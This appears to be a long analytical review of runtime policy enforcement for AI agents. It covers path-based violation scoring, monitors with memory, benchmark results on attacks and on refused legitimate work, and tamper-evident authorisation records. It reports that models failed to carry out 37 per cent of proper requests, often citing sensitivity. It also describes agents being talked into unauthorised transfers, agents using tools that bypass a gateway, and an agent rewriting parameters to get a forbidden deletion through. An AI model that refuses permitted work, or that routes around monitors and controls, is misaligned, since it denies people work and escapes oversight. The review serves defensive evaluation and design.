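Sometimes even one agent's full history is not enough. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier, which keeps knowledge of pending deals away from the people who trade. The advisory agent reads data about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but information may still cross the barrier. Software can detect this only if it has access to both agents' histories.

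### A score for the next step

Kaptein and colleagues write an execution path as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step s has a type, an input and an output. The step may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then has a path of its own. Before the agent takes its next step, software scores that step against every rule:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s∗, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
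```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π_j | Rule number j |
| A | The agent, with its registered details, such as its purpose and owner |
| P_i | The path so far: the i steps the agent has completed |
| s∗ | The proposed action: its type and input, but no output yet |
| Σ | The shared state: relevant facts about all the organisation's agents |

(Some of these letters have other meanings in Fatmi's decision function, where A is the action and P is the policy.)

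The number is the probability that the proposed action would violate rule j. The rule itself is deterministic, so an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the number. With k rules, the software combines their scores into v_i, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × … × (1 − π_k)
```

Each bracket is the probability that the action complies with one rule. The product of the brackets is the probability that it complies with every rule, and 1 minus that product is the probability that it violates at least one.

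A decision function, δ, then turns v_i into an outcome. The software can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or "steer" the agent, for instance by pausing for a person's approval or adding a hint to the model's instructions. Each organisation sets its own thresholds.

### An email after a sensitive file

Suppose an agent preparing a quarterly report reads a file that it is allowed to read and that has a sensitivity of 3, on a scale that ends at 4. The software records 3 as the highest sensitivity in this task so far, σ_max. After ten steps, the agent proposes sending an email to someone outside the company.

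When an action sends data outside, Kaptein and colleagues' data-export rule divides σ_max by σ_ceiling, the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns 0. Here it gives 3/4, or 0.75. Under another of their rules, the score rises steadily with the number of completed steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. If the maximum is 50, ten steps give 10/50, or 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.80.

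Suppose the company allows actions that score below 0.3, pauses those from 0.3 to 0.7, and blocks anything higher. The table compares this email with an identical one from an agent that has read nothing sensitive.

| | Nothing sensitive read | File of sensitivity 3 read |
|---|---|---|
| Data-export rule | 0 | 0.75 |
| Task-length rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined score | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Verdict with history | Pass | Block |
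| Verdict of a check that ignores history | Allow | Allow |

The check that ignores history has to treat both emails alike. If it refused both, the agent could never email anyone outside the company.

The multiplication is exact only if violations of the two rules are statistically independent. If emails that violate one rule tend to violate the other, the true probability is closer to 0.75. If the two violations never occur together, it is 0.95.

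### Why access control counts and prompting does not

In this framework, access control is a very simple rule that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. The result does not depend on the path, the action's input or the shared state, so Kaptein and colleagues call access control a "degenerate" special case.

Instructions in a prompt are "not a case at all", because they make forbidden emails rarer without scoring any of them. The paper's abstract lists prompts among the special cases, but this argument from the body is more consistent.

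This description of access control fits a list of roles much better than it fits the Cedar rule for refunds, which checks the amount and the card. AWS's temporal policies also check earlier calls. Kaptein and colleagues allow for this by saying that most implementations of access control ignore history. Their framework shows which facts a rule needs, but not that existing policy engines can't use them.

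### A limit for all agents together

The framework also limits violations across the whole organisation. Let u be the value of a task, v_T the violation score at its last step, and B the organisation's risk budget. E is the expected value, the average over the different ways the tasks might go. The sums cover every task of every agent active at the time.

```
maximise E[sum of u]   subject to   E[sum of v_T] ≤ B
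```

A budget of 0.1 means the company tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. Fifty tasks with final scores of 0.001 each add up to 0.05, which is within the budget. One more task that ends by sending the email above would bring the total to 0.85. The formula also includes the value of the tasks, because otherwise the company could meet any budget by blocking everything and getting no work done.

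Because v_T scores only the last step, it can miss an earlier violation. Suppose the email goes out, and the agent then saves a copy of the report in an internal folder and finishes. The last step sends nothing outside, so the data-export rule gives it 0, and the total doesn't include the leak. A company using this formula would do better to count the highest score of any action that went ahead, or to write rules whose scores stay high after a violation.

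### Tests of checks with memory

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment and describe their contribution as conceptual. The evidence that memory helps comes from other, mostly recent work.

A small pilot tested an agent under three arrangements, with 24 runs in total. The agent used one low-cost model and worked with imitation email, remote-login, code-hosting and payment services. The developer wrote four attacks, paired each with a closely related legitimate task, and ran all eight under each arrangement. The arrangement with memory evaluated the situation that would result from each action, given everything that had already happened.

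| Arrangement | Attacks that reached the forbidden result | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Check on each call separately | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Check with memory | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The separate checks did even worse than the table suggests, because in the one attack that failed, the model stopped before any check had refused it. But there were only four attacks, and a system that misses half of all attacks would still stop all four about one time in 16. The same person designed the attacks and the defence, and the attacks did not adapt when the software refused a step.

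Hossain and colleagues ran a larger test with their monitor, which records which files an agent made from which sources and blocks an action if the result would violate the user's instructions or if evidence is missing. Without the monitor, two agents caused forbidden effects in 52 and 58 of their 120 malicious runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

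Those figures compare a monitor with no monitor. To isolate the value of memory, the researchers removed the accumulated state and kept the rest of the monitor. It then caught 16 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and the first agent caused forbidden effects in 31 runs, up from 6. This is the best evidence here for the third view, although both agents used small open models with about eight billion parameters and the test attacks came from only 24 templates.

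Order can matter as well as origin. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, software that enforces rules such as requiring a customer-service agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Agent-C compares each proposed call with earlier calls and their results. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another. In simulated shop and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.

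Full compliance is unsurprising, since the software rejects every call that breaks its rules. More interestingly, the agents did not become less useful. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Some of the rules don't depend on the sequence of actions, however. One requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card, which software can check from the order and the refund request alone.

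### Where the labels and probabilities come from

The file in the email example already had a sensitivity of 3. Somebody has to assign that number, and the software will treat it as correct. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language in which an application can declare that a certain tool turns a confidential report into a public summary. They point out that changing a label does not remove secret content. If the tool leaves a customer's name in the summary, the monitor will still treat the summary as public.

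Turning labels into probabilities is harder still. If the company's scale ended at 5 instead of 4, the same file would score 0.6 instead of 0.75, although the risk of a leak would be the same. Similarly, an agent that has taken ten of its 50 permitted steps does not necessarily have a 20 per cent chance of committing a violation. For a score of 0.75 to be a real probability, about three-quarters of the actions that receive it would have to be violations. Kaptein and colleagues say that there are not yet enough labelled execution records to check this, and they call calibration the central open problem.

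Uncalibrated scores can also become too high when combined. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so most of an agent's useful actions could be paused even though no single rule returns a high score. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules without enforcement at first and checking them against a representative sample of past runs.

Their best reply is that most practical rules need no probabilities. For example, whether an agent has read restricted data is a yes-or-no question. Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, sells a policy engine based on the paper, and its rules either pass or fail. The engine weights each failure by its severity and by default takes the highest result instead of multiplying. A score of 0 allows the action, a score of 1 blocks it, and anything in between produces a warning. Under those defaults,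 the email's scores of 0.75 and 0.2 would give 0.75, and the email would go out with a warning. So rules about paths can work without the paper's mathematics, but then the risk budget no longer means an expected number of violations.

Even when labels are correct, the data-export rule can block harmless actions. Once the agent has read the sensitive file, the rule gives every later outside email in that task a score of 0.75, including one that only proposes a meeting time. Software can instead track where the contents of each email came from, as Hossain and colleagues do for files. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, compare outgoing text with fragments of what the agent has read. In 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, this caused at least one refusal. In one test with imitation email, the software refused an agent's request but, after the agent rewrote the parameters,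 wrongly let through a request to delete messages permanently.

### The cost of shared state

A rule that depends on earlier actions works only if the monitoring software has observed those actions. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of the agents' activity from their monitor, it caught 63.8 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2 per cent. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, to 76.7 per cent, because the monitor blocks an action when evidence is missing.

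Several agents may also read the shared state at the same moment. Suppose the shop has refunded 1,400 dollars under its daily cap of 2,000, and two agents each request a refund of 480. Each check reads 1,400, calculates 1,880 and allows the refund, bringing the day's total to 2,360. To prevent this, the software has to read and update the total as one indivisible operation, as Xu and colleagues require for their authorisation budgets, though agents then sometimes have to wait for each other. Kaptein and colleagues let copies of the shared state differ briefly in their implementation, and acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents are active at once.

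The state is also sensitive, because a ledger that can enforce an information barrier shows which agents have touched which deals, and the full path may contain the documents the company wants to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two tiers, with scores and verdicts widely available to auditors and the contents of each step under stricter control.

The software rarely needs the full sequence of actions for everyday decisions. It can keep a short summary with details such as the highest data sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. A summary uses fewer resources and reveals less, but somebody must decide in advance what it will record. If a company later wants a rule about which country the data came from, it can't apply that rule to tasks whose summaries didn't record the country.

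Judging sequences also depends on how long the software keeps its history. Kyvvu's engine keeps a separate history for each task and erases it when the task ends. An agent could read a sensitive file in one task, save an extract in its notes, and email the extract in the next task, when the engine no longer has a record of the read. The engine can use some counts across tasks, such as how often an agent has taken a kind of step in the past hour, but those would not show where the extract came from. Zhang and colleagues keep text fragments in a store of limited size and discard the oldest, so a long enough session can remove a fragment needed for a later check.

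### Adding running totals to single-action checks

Supporters of single-action checks can reply that such checks can still take some account of earlier actions. Uchibeke admits that the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call independently, so someone could split a large transfer into several small ones, which bankers call structuring. A draft of the next version adds a total for each agent over a rolling period. If the software keeps that total by order, an agent that has already refunded $310 for one order cannot get round a $500 limit by refunding another $310.

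Other systems count uses instead of money. In *ToolFence* (2026), each permitted kind of call has a limited number of uses, and a monitor checks how many remain before every call. *Agenra* also deducts a use before the tool runs, and the use still counts if the call fails.

Limits on how many times an agent may act can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The software checks two permissions in order, the first for B and the second for A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the software counts the deletion against the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B and the legitimate task fails. The change also lets the agent delete A twice. Their software checks such changes in advance. Among 51 test revisions, it approved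 all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

A running total catches only harm that adds up. Other sequences require a different kind of memory.

| Forbidden result | What the software has to remember |
|---|---|
| Small refunds that together exceed a cap | A sum, by order, agent or company |
| An outside email after reading a confidential file | The highest sensitivity so far |
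| Raw invoice rows in a file meant for totals | The sources of each file |
| Access to an order before an identity check | Whether the check succeeded, and for which customer |
| Deal information that crosses a barrier | What every agent on both sides has read |

Fatmi could put all of this into S, the state that Faramesh uses for each decision. Kaptein and colleagues recommend compressing the path into a short summary. If S contained the same summary, the two systems could give the same verdict on every action. Kaptein and colleagues' argument therefore works against checks that have no memory, but not against single-action checks whose state holds enough information.

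The path framework is still useful because it requires designers to work out which past facts a rule needs before they decide what to store. Fatmi's examples of state are mostly counters, budgets and approvals, which would not show that report.csv contains raw invoices. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) replies directly to Kaptein and colleagues and treats the approaches as largely complementary. It specifies when software must check an agent, such as before or after an action, and a rule about paths could run at any of those points.

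### Replaying a verdict that depended on history

When a customer or regulator questions the blocked email, an auditor will need more than the email and the policy version. At every step, Kaptein and colleagues store the agent, its path, the shared state, the proposed action, the score and the outcome. A record that allows replay would need at least the following for this email.

| Part of the record | Example |
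|---|---|
| Agent and registered version | Report agent, version 12 |
| Proposed action | The full email, its recipient and any attachments |
| History the rules used | Highest sensitivity 3, ten completed steps |
| Shared state at that moment | Any barriers in force and what other agents had read |
| Rules and settings | Data-export rule with a scale ending at 4, task limit of 50 steps, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 |
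| Result | Score 0.80, blocked |

The record has to preserve the file's sensitivity label as it was at the time of the decision. Suppose somebody later lowers the label from 3 to 1. An auditor who uses the current label gets 0.25 from the data-export rule and 0.40 overall, which would mean pausing the email instead of blocking it. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the software made a mistake.

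The summary must also link to the steps it is based on. From "highest sensitivity 3" alone, an auditor can recompute the verdict but cannot tell whether the agent really read a file with that sensitivity. To check that, the auditor needs the entry for the reading step, with the file's identity and label. If the rule concerned several agents, the auditor also needs the other agents' entries, in the order the software received them.

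Some settings make replay impossible. Kyvvu's engine can write each task's steps to a log before it erases the history, but an administrator can turn the log off. With a privacy setting on, the log keeps only the field names and length of inputs and outputs. An auditor could still count the steps, but couldn't rerun a rule that searches messages for social security numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stored events are enough to reconstruct what an agent did. In all 63 test scenarios, on each of two platforms, replaying the events produced the same graph of actions and data that the software had built during the run. But both graphs came from the same events, so an action that the software never observed would be missing from both.

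## Whether enforcement stops unauthorised actions, and what it costs

A company choosing among these designs needs to know how many unauthorised actions each one stops, and how many authorised actions it stops by mistake. The best-known results mainly cover the first number.

### The Vault contest

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in Vault, a public contest run by APort in which participants try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it should not make. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions, of which 2,419 were refusals. Uchibeke compares the most permissive of the contest's five tiers with the most restrictive, which carried a $5,000 prize.

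| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Authorisation decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Tier 1 has more successes than decisions because seven successes date from before APort had fully connected the software.)

In 202 of the tier 1 attempts, about a quarter, the model declined and no request reached the decision point. The software allowed 581 of the 586 requests that did. This was correct because the tier 1 policy had high limits and allowed payments to any merchant. Both tiers ran the same enforcement software, so the contest compares a loose policy with a strict one.

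The tier 5 policy was so strict that the result doesn't show whether the software can distinguish a good transfer from a bad one. Uchibeke lists the policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer could go through, legitimate or not. An agent with no connection to the bank would also have withstood the 879 attempts. The result does show that the software enforced the policy even when the model was deceived. In multiple sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, the model requested it, and the software blocked it.

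Elsewhere the paper says the tier 5 policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits, and the refusal counts give this some support. All 1,911 decisions in tier 5 were refusals. At most 1,453 of these were for a missing capability, since that is the total for the whole contest, and 150 were for malformed requests. The other refusals, at least 308, must have failed some other check, which should not happen if the agent had no capabilities at all. Either way, Uchibeke reports no legitimate transfer that the software had to let through.

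Participants also chose their own tier, and tier 5 attracted some more persistent ones, so 74.6 per cent is a poor guide to how often a model gives in to the general public. This self-selection matters little for the result of zero, because persuasion cannot change a fixed limit.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38 to 100 per cent, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached its tool. Kodathala acknowledges the same weakness in this test, calling it "immediate" that a policy which denies a tool will deny it, and argues that the result is valuable because it is the same for every model. The gateway can only block calls that pass through it. In separate tests, two agent runtimes kept built-in tools that bypassed the gateway, and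 the model used those instead.

### Faramesh on one machine

Fatmi measured Faramesh on a single Apple M1 workstation, with one process, a local ledger, requests generated by a test program and, by default, 256 policies. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. In a repeatability test, all 10,000 runs produced the same digest, so the canonical form is stable. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the software refused or held the action every time, but software that refused everything would have passed both this test and the repeatability test.

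A further measure, coverage, concerns actions that get round the check. The tool in this test runs only if it receives a signed token from the decision point, and Fatmi defines coverage as:

```
coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid token ÷ all attempts to execute)
```

Coverage was 0.9987 when the test included deliberate attempts at bypass and 0.9993 when it did not. Taken literally, this means that 13 actions in every 10,000 attempts ran without authorisation in the first case and 7 in the second. Yet in Fatmi's table of five kinds of bypass attempt, each repeated at least 10,000 times, every attempt failed. If nothing ran without a token, coverage should be exactly 1.

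Fatmi attributes the gap to test requests that never receive a token and, in the normal mode, to injected faults and malformed requests. Perhaps the program counted these as executions even though the tool rejected them. If so, coverage reflects how many bad requests the tester included and does not measure enforcement. If some of them actually ran, the system can be bypassed, and a shop that issues 10,000 refunds should expect about seven unauthorised ones. The published figures fit either explanation, and the raw counts would be enough to decide between them.

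Even perfect coverage here would apply only to tools built to demand the token, and an outside payment provider's system normally isn't.

### PCAS and the rise from 48 to 93 per cent

A test is more informative when the agent has real work to finish as well as rules it could break. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of PCAS, the academic system that Uchibeke cites as evidence for a new control category. The test used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays an airline or shop customer and the agent has to help while following a long written policy. Agents without PCAS had the policy in their instructions, while agents with PCAS had no policy text and learned the rules only from the explanations that came with PCAS's refusals.

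With PCAS, 84 of 90 trials passed (93 per cent), compared with 43 of 90 (48 per cent) without it. The paper's abstract describes these percentages as compliance rates, but it also reports no violations under PCAS, which would make compliance 100 per cent. In the six trials that failed under PCAS, the agent broke no rule but did not complete the task.

The 90 trials covered only six tasks, which three models each attempted five times. Palumbo and colleagues chose each task to provoke a particular kind of violation, such as cancelling a flight for a reason the airline does not accept. Task completion rose overall, although one model did worse on the booking task. Runs took about 20 per cent longer.

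A later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, better shows how enforcement affects ordinary work. It covers all 164 airline and shop tasks, with 1,968 trials under enforcement and 1,968 without, and this time both groups had the policy text. With enforcement, completion rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. These gains are far smaller than the first one, as expected when most tasks are unlikely to lead the agent to break a rule.

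The airline gain came from cases in which the software had refused an action. Completion rose from 38.6 to 69.7 per cent in those cases and stayed at 84.8 per cent in the rest. Blocking an action can help an agent complete a task because the benchmark checks the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation that goes through usually counts as a failure. Of the 68 airline runs with a refusal, 52 still ended in success.

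### Legitimate work refused

The downsides of enforcement are easier to see on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday office, banking and travel tasks and plants hostile instructions in some of the text they read. Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies on it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested rules that a language model extracted from a written policy and a program then checked for defects. Kodathala used a list of approved payees.

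| Test on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, without and with enforcement | Harmless tasks completed, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, policy on the source of each input | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, stricter policy | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Kodathala, banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

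Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies, the stricter of which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Compared with the other policy, it almost halved the work the agent finished, and the difference in successful attacks was within the margin of error.

Kodathala's 20-point drop came from one legitimate payment to a new payee, which suggests that there were only five harmless tasks. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker's aims, but even without it, no attack succeeded against the two models in that test.

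One of the banking tasks shows why such losses are hard to avoid. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The rules that Yu and colleagues tested allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so they block payments to the genuine account as well as to an attacker's. On other groups of tasks, where agents often have to act on something they have just read, the same approach reduced task completion by up to 76 points.

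Yu and colleagues come closest to counting both the violations that enforcement misses and the acceptable calls it refuses. On τ²-bench, their rules cut the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in the retail tasks. They then applied the rules to recordings of runs that had succeeded without enforcement. The rules would have refused 109 calls, of which a stronger language model judged 57 acceptable.

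Most of that disagreement is about how to read the policy. In 48 of the 57 cases, a customer had said "yes" once to several changes, and the question was whether that "yes" covered all of them or only the first. Yu and colleagues think the policy's wording favours the strict reading. Under the looser reading, the airline agent's violation rate without enforcement would have been 36.8 per cent instead of 66.3 per cent. Of the other nine refusals, six were right on the facts, and three blocked a cabin upgrade that the policy allows.

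Yu and colleagues also compared their rules with a hand-written set, but this check missed the upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they agreed with all 228 airline refusals. Palumbo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they had a language model translate the airline's policy five times and used the same model to judge recorded decisions. Every translation agreed with all of those judgements, but one later failed all five trials of a cancellation task. The recordings included only three cancellations, all improper, so a rule that refused every cancellation matched all the judgements on cancellations.

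Replaying old runs can expose rules that block legitimate actions, if the runs include enough legitimate work. Using this method, Yu and colleagues found that an early rule for a telephone company would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Several smaller tests report perfect or very poor scores, and both need careful interpretation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but according to the paper, the catalogue was small and designed together with the rules. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reported no successful attacks, and no false alarms in 50 harmless dialogues per case study. This is encouraging, but 50 dialogues without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6 per cent. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), agents completed none of 108 harmless tasks outright.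 36 of them ended as drafts for a person to review, and 67 failed because the agent produced a malformed call, not because of the policy.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks in one benchmark and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 runs are attacks. At those rates, the rules would flag about seven attacks and 2,930 harmless runs, or more than 400 false alarms for each attack caught.

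Better test designs now exist. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compares runs with and without a gate. In one pair of runs, the agent proposed the same seven calls both times, and the gate blocked only the forbidden one. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair make the same request, but one fact about who is asking, or what they may do, makes it proper in one and improper in the other. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so refusing everything scores zero.

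Ten leading models passed 49 per cent of these pairs when they had the relevant facts. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect gate, one that blocks every improper call and no proper one, would raise the pass rate only to 63 per cent. The models failed to carry out 37 per cent of the proper requests, often saying the data was sensitive, and a gate cannot make those calls for them. A company that counted only its decision point's refusals would miss this lost work.

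### Delay and throughput

Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for APort's cloud service to make a decision, over 1,000 requests for each type of call. This excludes network time between the client and the service. Running the check locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process. Kodathala's figure of at most 0.03 milliseconds covers only the time to evaluate the rules, not the time each call takes to reach the gateway's machine.

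For a task of 200 tool calls, one after another, these figures add up as follows.

| Delay per call | Total for 200 calls |
|---|---|
| 0.03 ms (Kodathala, rules only) | 0.006 seconds |
| 2 ms (close to Fatmi's median) | 0.4 seconds |
| 53 ms (Uchibeke, cloud service) | 10.6 seconds |
| 174 ms (Uchibeke, local) | 34.8 seconds |

A call to the model takes much longer than any of these checks. Kodathala recorded between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds per call, so 200 calls would take from under four minutes to more than 40. Even at 53 milliseconds each, the checks would add less than 5 per cent to that time.

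Refusals add more time than checks because the model has to read the explanation and try something else. A single extra call to the model takes 12.5 seconds, longer than all 200 checks by the cloud service. In a drug-safety test by Palumbo and colleagues, enforcement raised the average run time from 65.8 to 102.5 seconds, which they attribute to agents being refused, seeking approval and trying again. The test exaggerates the increase a little because its approval tool always turned down the first request. A wrongly refused action slows the agent even when it finds another way to finish. If the software holds the action for a supervisor, the wait may last hours.

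How many actions these systems can handle is less certain than how much delay they add. Fatmi reports 7,800 actions a minute for one worker, or 130 a second, which is enough for a shop. Uchibeke tested up to about 1,000 simultaneous evaluations and says that large companies may need 10,000 or more a second.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests applies an organisation's own policy to its daily work and counts both kinds of error. The shop could run such a test with its refund agent. For a few months, the decision point would give a verdict on every real request without enforcing it. Refunds staff, who know what the policy means, would then judge a sample of the requests without seeing the verdicts.

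The sample would have to include refunds that the software allowed, or the shop would never find the bad ones that the software missed. If one refund in 1,000 breaks the policy, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one violation, so the staff should sample large and unusual refunds more heavily and then adjust the totals to correct for that. Two people should judge each request independently. If they disagree, as they might over the customer who says "yes" once to several changes, the policy is unclear and the shop should count the case separately.

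A trial without enforcement can't show what the agent does after a refusal. In a second stage, the shop would enforce the verdicts for a random half of its small refunds, then compare the two halves on how many customers got the right result and how long it took. It would also check the payment provider's statement against the decisions to find any refund that never passed the decision point.

The shop could use both error rates to decide whether a rule is worth having. Suppose a bad refund costs 480 dollars on average, and each wrong refusal costs 12 dollars in staff time. A rule that stops 15 bad refunds a month and wrongly refuses 300 good ones saves 7,200 dollars and costs 3,600. If it stopped the same 15 bad refunds but wrongly refused 700 good ones, it would cost 8,400 dollars and lose the shop money.

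## What an authorisation record can prove

The shop can check its decisions against the payment provider's statement because it knows how its own software works, but an outsider has less information. Suppose an insurer asks the shop to prove that its rules authorised a 480-dollar refund a year earlier, and the shop sends a signed record with the decision "allow". The insurer could infer five claims from that record, and each needs separate support.

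| Claim | What can support it | Effect of an advisory deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the record | A signature from the time of the decision, a hash chain, and checkpoints that outsiders hold | None |
| The decision came before the action | A single-use value that the decision creates and the action requires | No proof of order for actions that go ahead without the value |
| The approved action is the one carried out | A check at the moment of release, or a digest computed by whoever received the request | The agent can send a different request |
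| No action is missing | Exclusive control of credentials, and comparison with outside records | The agent can act without asking |
| The decision was right | Nothing in the record | None |

Most readers won't know how a given system produced its records. Bradley B's draft on decision records therefore requires each record, or a declaration that governs it, to disclose four facts:

1. What the signature covers, which depends on whether the software signed at the time of the decision or later.
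2. What establishes the order of the decision and the action, and whether the party that wrote the record also controls that mechanism.
3. Whether the component that wrote the record also enforces decisions.
4. Which rule the software used to set any deadline.

According to the draft, a record that omits any of these looks stronger than it is, and nobody will notice the omission unless they ask.

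### Whether anyone has altered the record

Signatures and hash chains expose edits by people who don't have the signing key, but the shop has that key. It could rewrite an embarrassing entry from last March, recompute every later one and sign them all again. An auditor could catch this only with a copy or a checkpoint from before the change. A checkpoint is a signed digest of the latest point in the chain. If the shop sends one to the auditor every midnight, it can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last checkpoint.

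Late signing also leaves time to alter a record. Suppose an employee changes "refuse" to "allow" in an unsigned database in March, and the shop exports and signs the entry in June. The signature is valid, and so is any hash chain that the software computes over the export.

An auditor also needs to know what the chain covers. In the reference software for Munoz's Permit format, each link covers an entry's identifying fields and the digest of the previous link. A separate digest, computed periodically, covers the entries' contents. An auditor who recomputed only the links could confirm that no entry had been removed from the middle of the chain, but not that the recorded decisions were unchanged.

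The operator of a log can also keep two versions of it. Suppose both are identical through entry 500, and entry 501 in the shop managers' version is a refusal. The insurer's version omits that refusal and puts the next entry in its place. Each version has valid links and signatures, so neither reader sees anything wrong until they compare their digests for entry 501. Munoz acknowledges that the Permit format does not by itself prevent this, and recommends outside witnesses.

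The reference software has outside authorities timestamp its checkpoints and also publishes them to an external store. Timestamps alone would not expose an operator who shows two versions of the record, because a timestamping authority stamps any digest it receives without comparing it with earlier ones. The external store helps more, provided every reader sees the same copy. Both measures cover checkpoints rather than individual Permits, so the operator could still show two versions of anything recorded since the last checkpoint.

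Kühlewind and Birkholz say a transparency log gives every reader the same history. But if an organisation needs protection against a dishonest log, they suggest registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

A log's receipt shows that the log accepted a statement, not that the statement is true. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, notes that SCITT, the framework behind the Permit format, is deliberately agnostic about the authority behind a statement. A false record of an approval could therefore receive a genuine receipt.

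None of this depends on enforcement, so the records of an advisory deployment can be as hard to alter as any others.

### Whether the decision came first

Bradley B distinguishes correspondence from precedence. Two records correspond if they agree about what happened, for example because they contain the same digest. Precedence means that the evidence also establishes the order of the decision and the action. When software reports that two records match, a reader can easily assume that the match also establishes the order.

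Suppose a company, the operator, runs an agent that pays suppliers through a bank. The agent makes a payment of 8,000 dollars, and each organisation records the time from its own clock.

| Event | Time in the organisation's record | Time on an accurate clock |
|---|---|---|
| The operator allows the payment | 10:00:03 | 10:00:03 |
| The bank makes the payment | 10:00:05 | 10:00:01 |

The two records contain the same digest, so they correspond. The money left two seconds before the decision, but the bank's clock runs four seconds fast, so the records show the payment two seconds after the decision. A recorded gap of two seconds proves the order only if the clocks differ by less than two seconds.

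Better clocks would prevent this innocent error, but an operator could still pay first and then write 10:00:00 in its record, because the signature covers whatever time the software wrote.

An outside timestamp is harder to fake, but it shows only that a document existed by a certain time. If an independent service stamps the operator's record at 10:00:04, the decision existed by then. To prove that the decision came first, somebody must also show that the payment happened after 10:00:04. A stamp on the bank's record at 10:00:06 doesn't show this, because the bank could have paid at 10:00:01 and requested the stamp five seconds later. Bradley B accepts this method only if both sides obtain outside timestamps and the bank obtains its timestamp at the moment of payment. Readers then have to trust that the bank did so.

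A single-use value settles the order without any clocks:

1. The decision point allows the payment and creates a long random number, which it includes in the signed record.
2. The agent sends the payment request to the bank with the number and the decision point's signature over both.
3. The bank checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the number before, and pays.
4. The bank includes the number in its own record of the payment.

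Nobody could have known the number before the decision point created it, so a payment that required it must have come later. An auditor who suspects the operator needs more proof, because the operator could create a number, use it to pay, and only then write a decision that contains it. The bank can prevent this by requiring and storing the digest of the whole signed record, since nobody can compute the digest of a record that doesn't exist yet.

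The bank must accept each number only once. Otherwise a single decision could come before ten payments of 8,000 dollars, and each would pass the test.

The number also needs an expiry, because it proves that the decision came before the action but not how long before. Bradley B calls precedence without a time limit "what a stale authority looks like from the inside". Suppose the operator allows a payment in March, its contract with the supplier ends in June, and the agent presents the unused number in September. The number would still prove that the decision came first, even though the contract had ended.

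The operator has to state the rule for the expiry beforehand, as with any deadline in Bradley B's draft. If the operator explained a six-month expiry only after the September payment, the auditor could not tell whether the rule already existed or was made up afterwards as an excuse.

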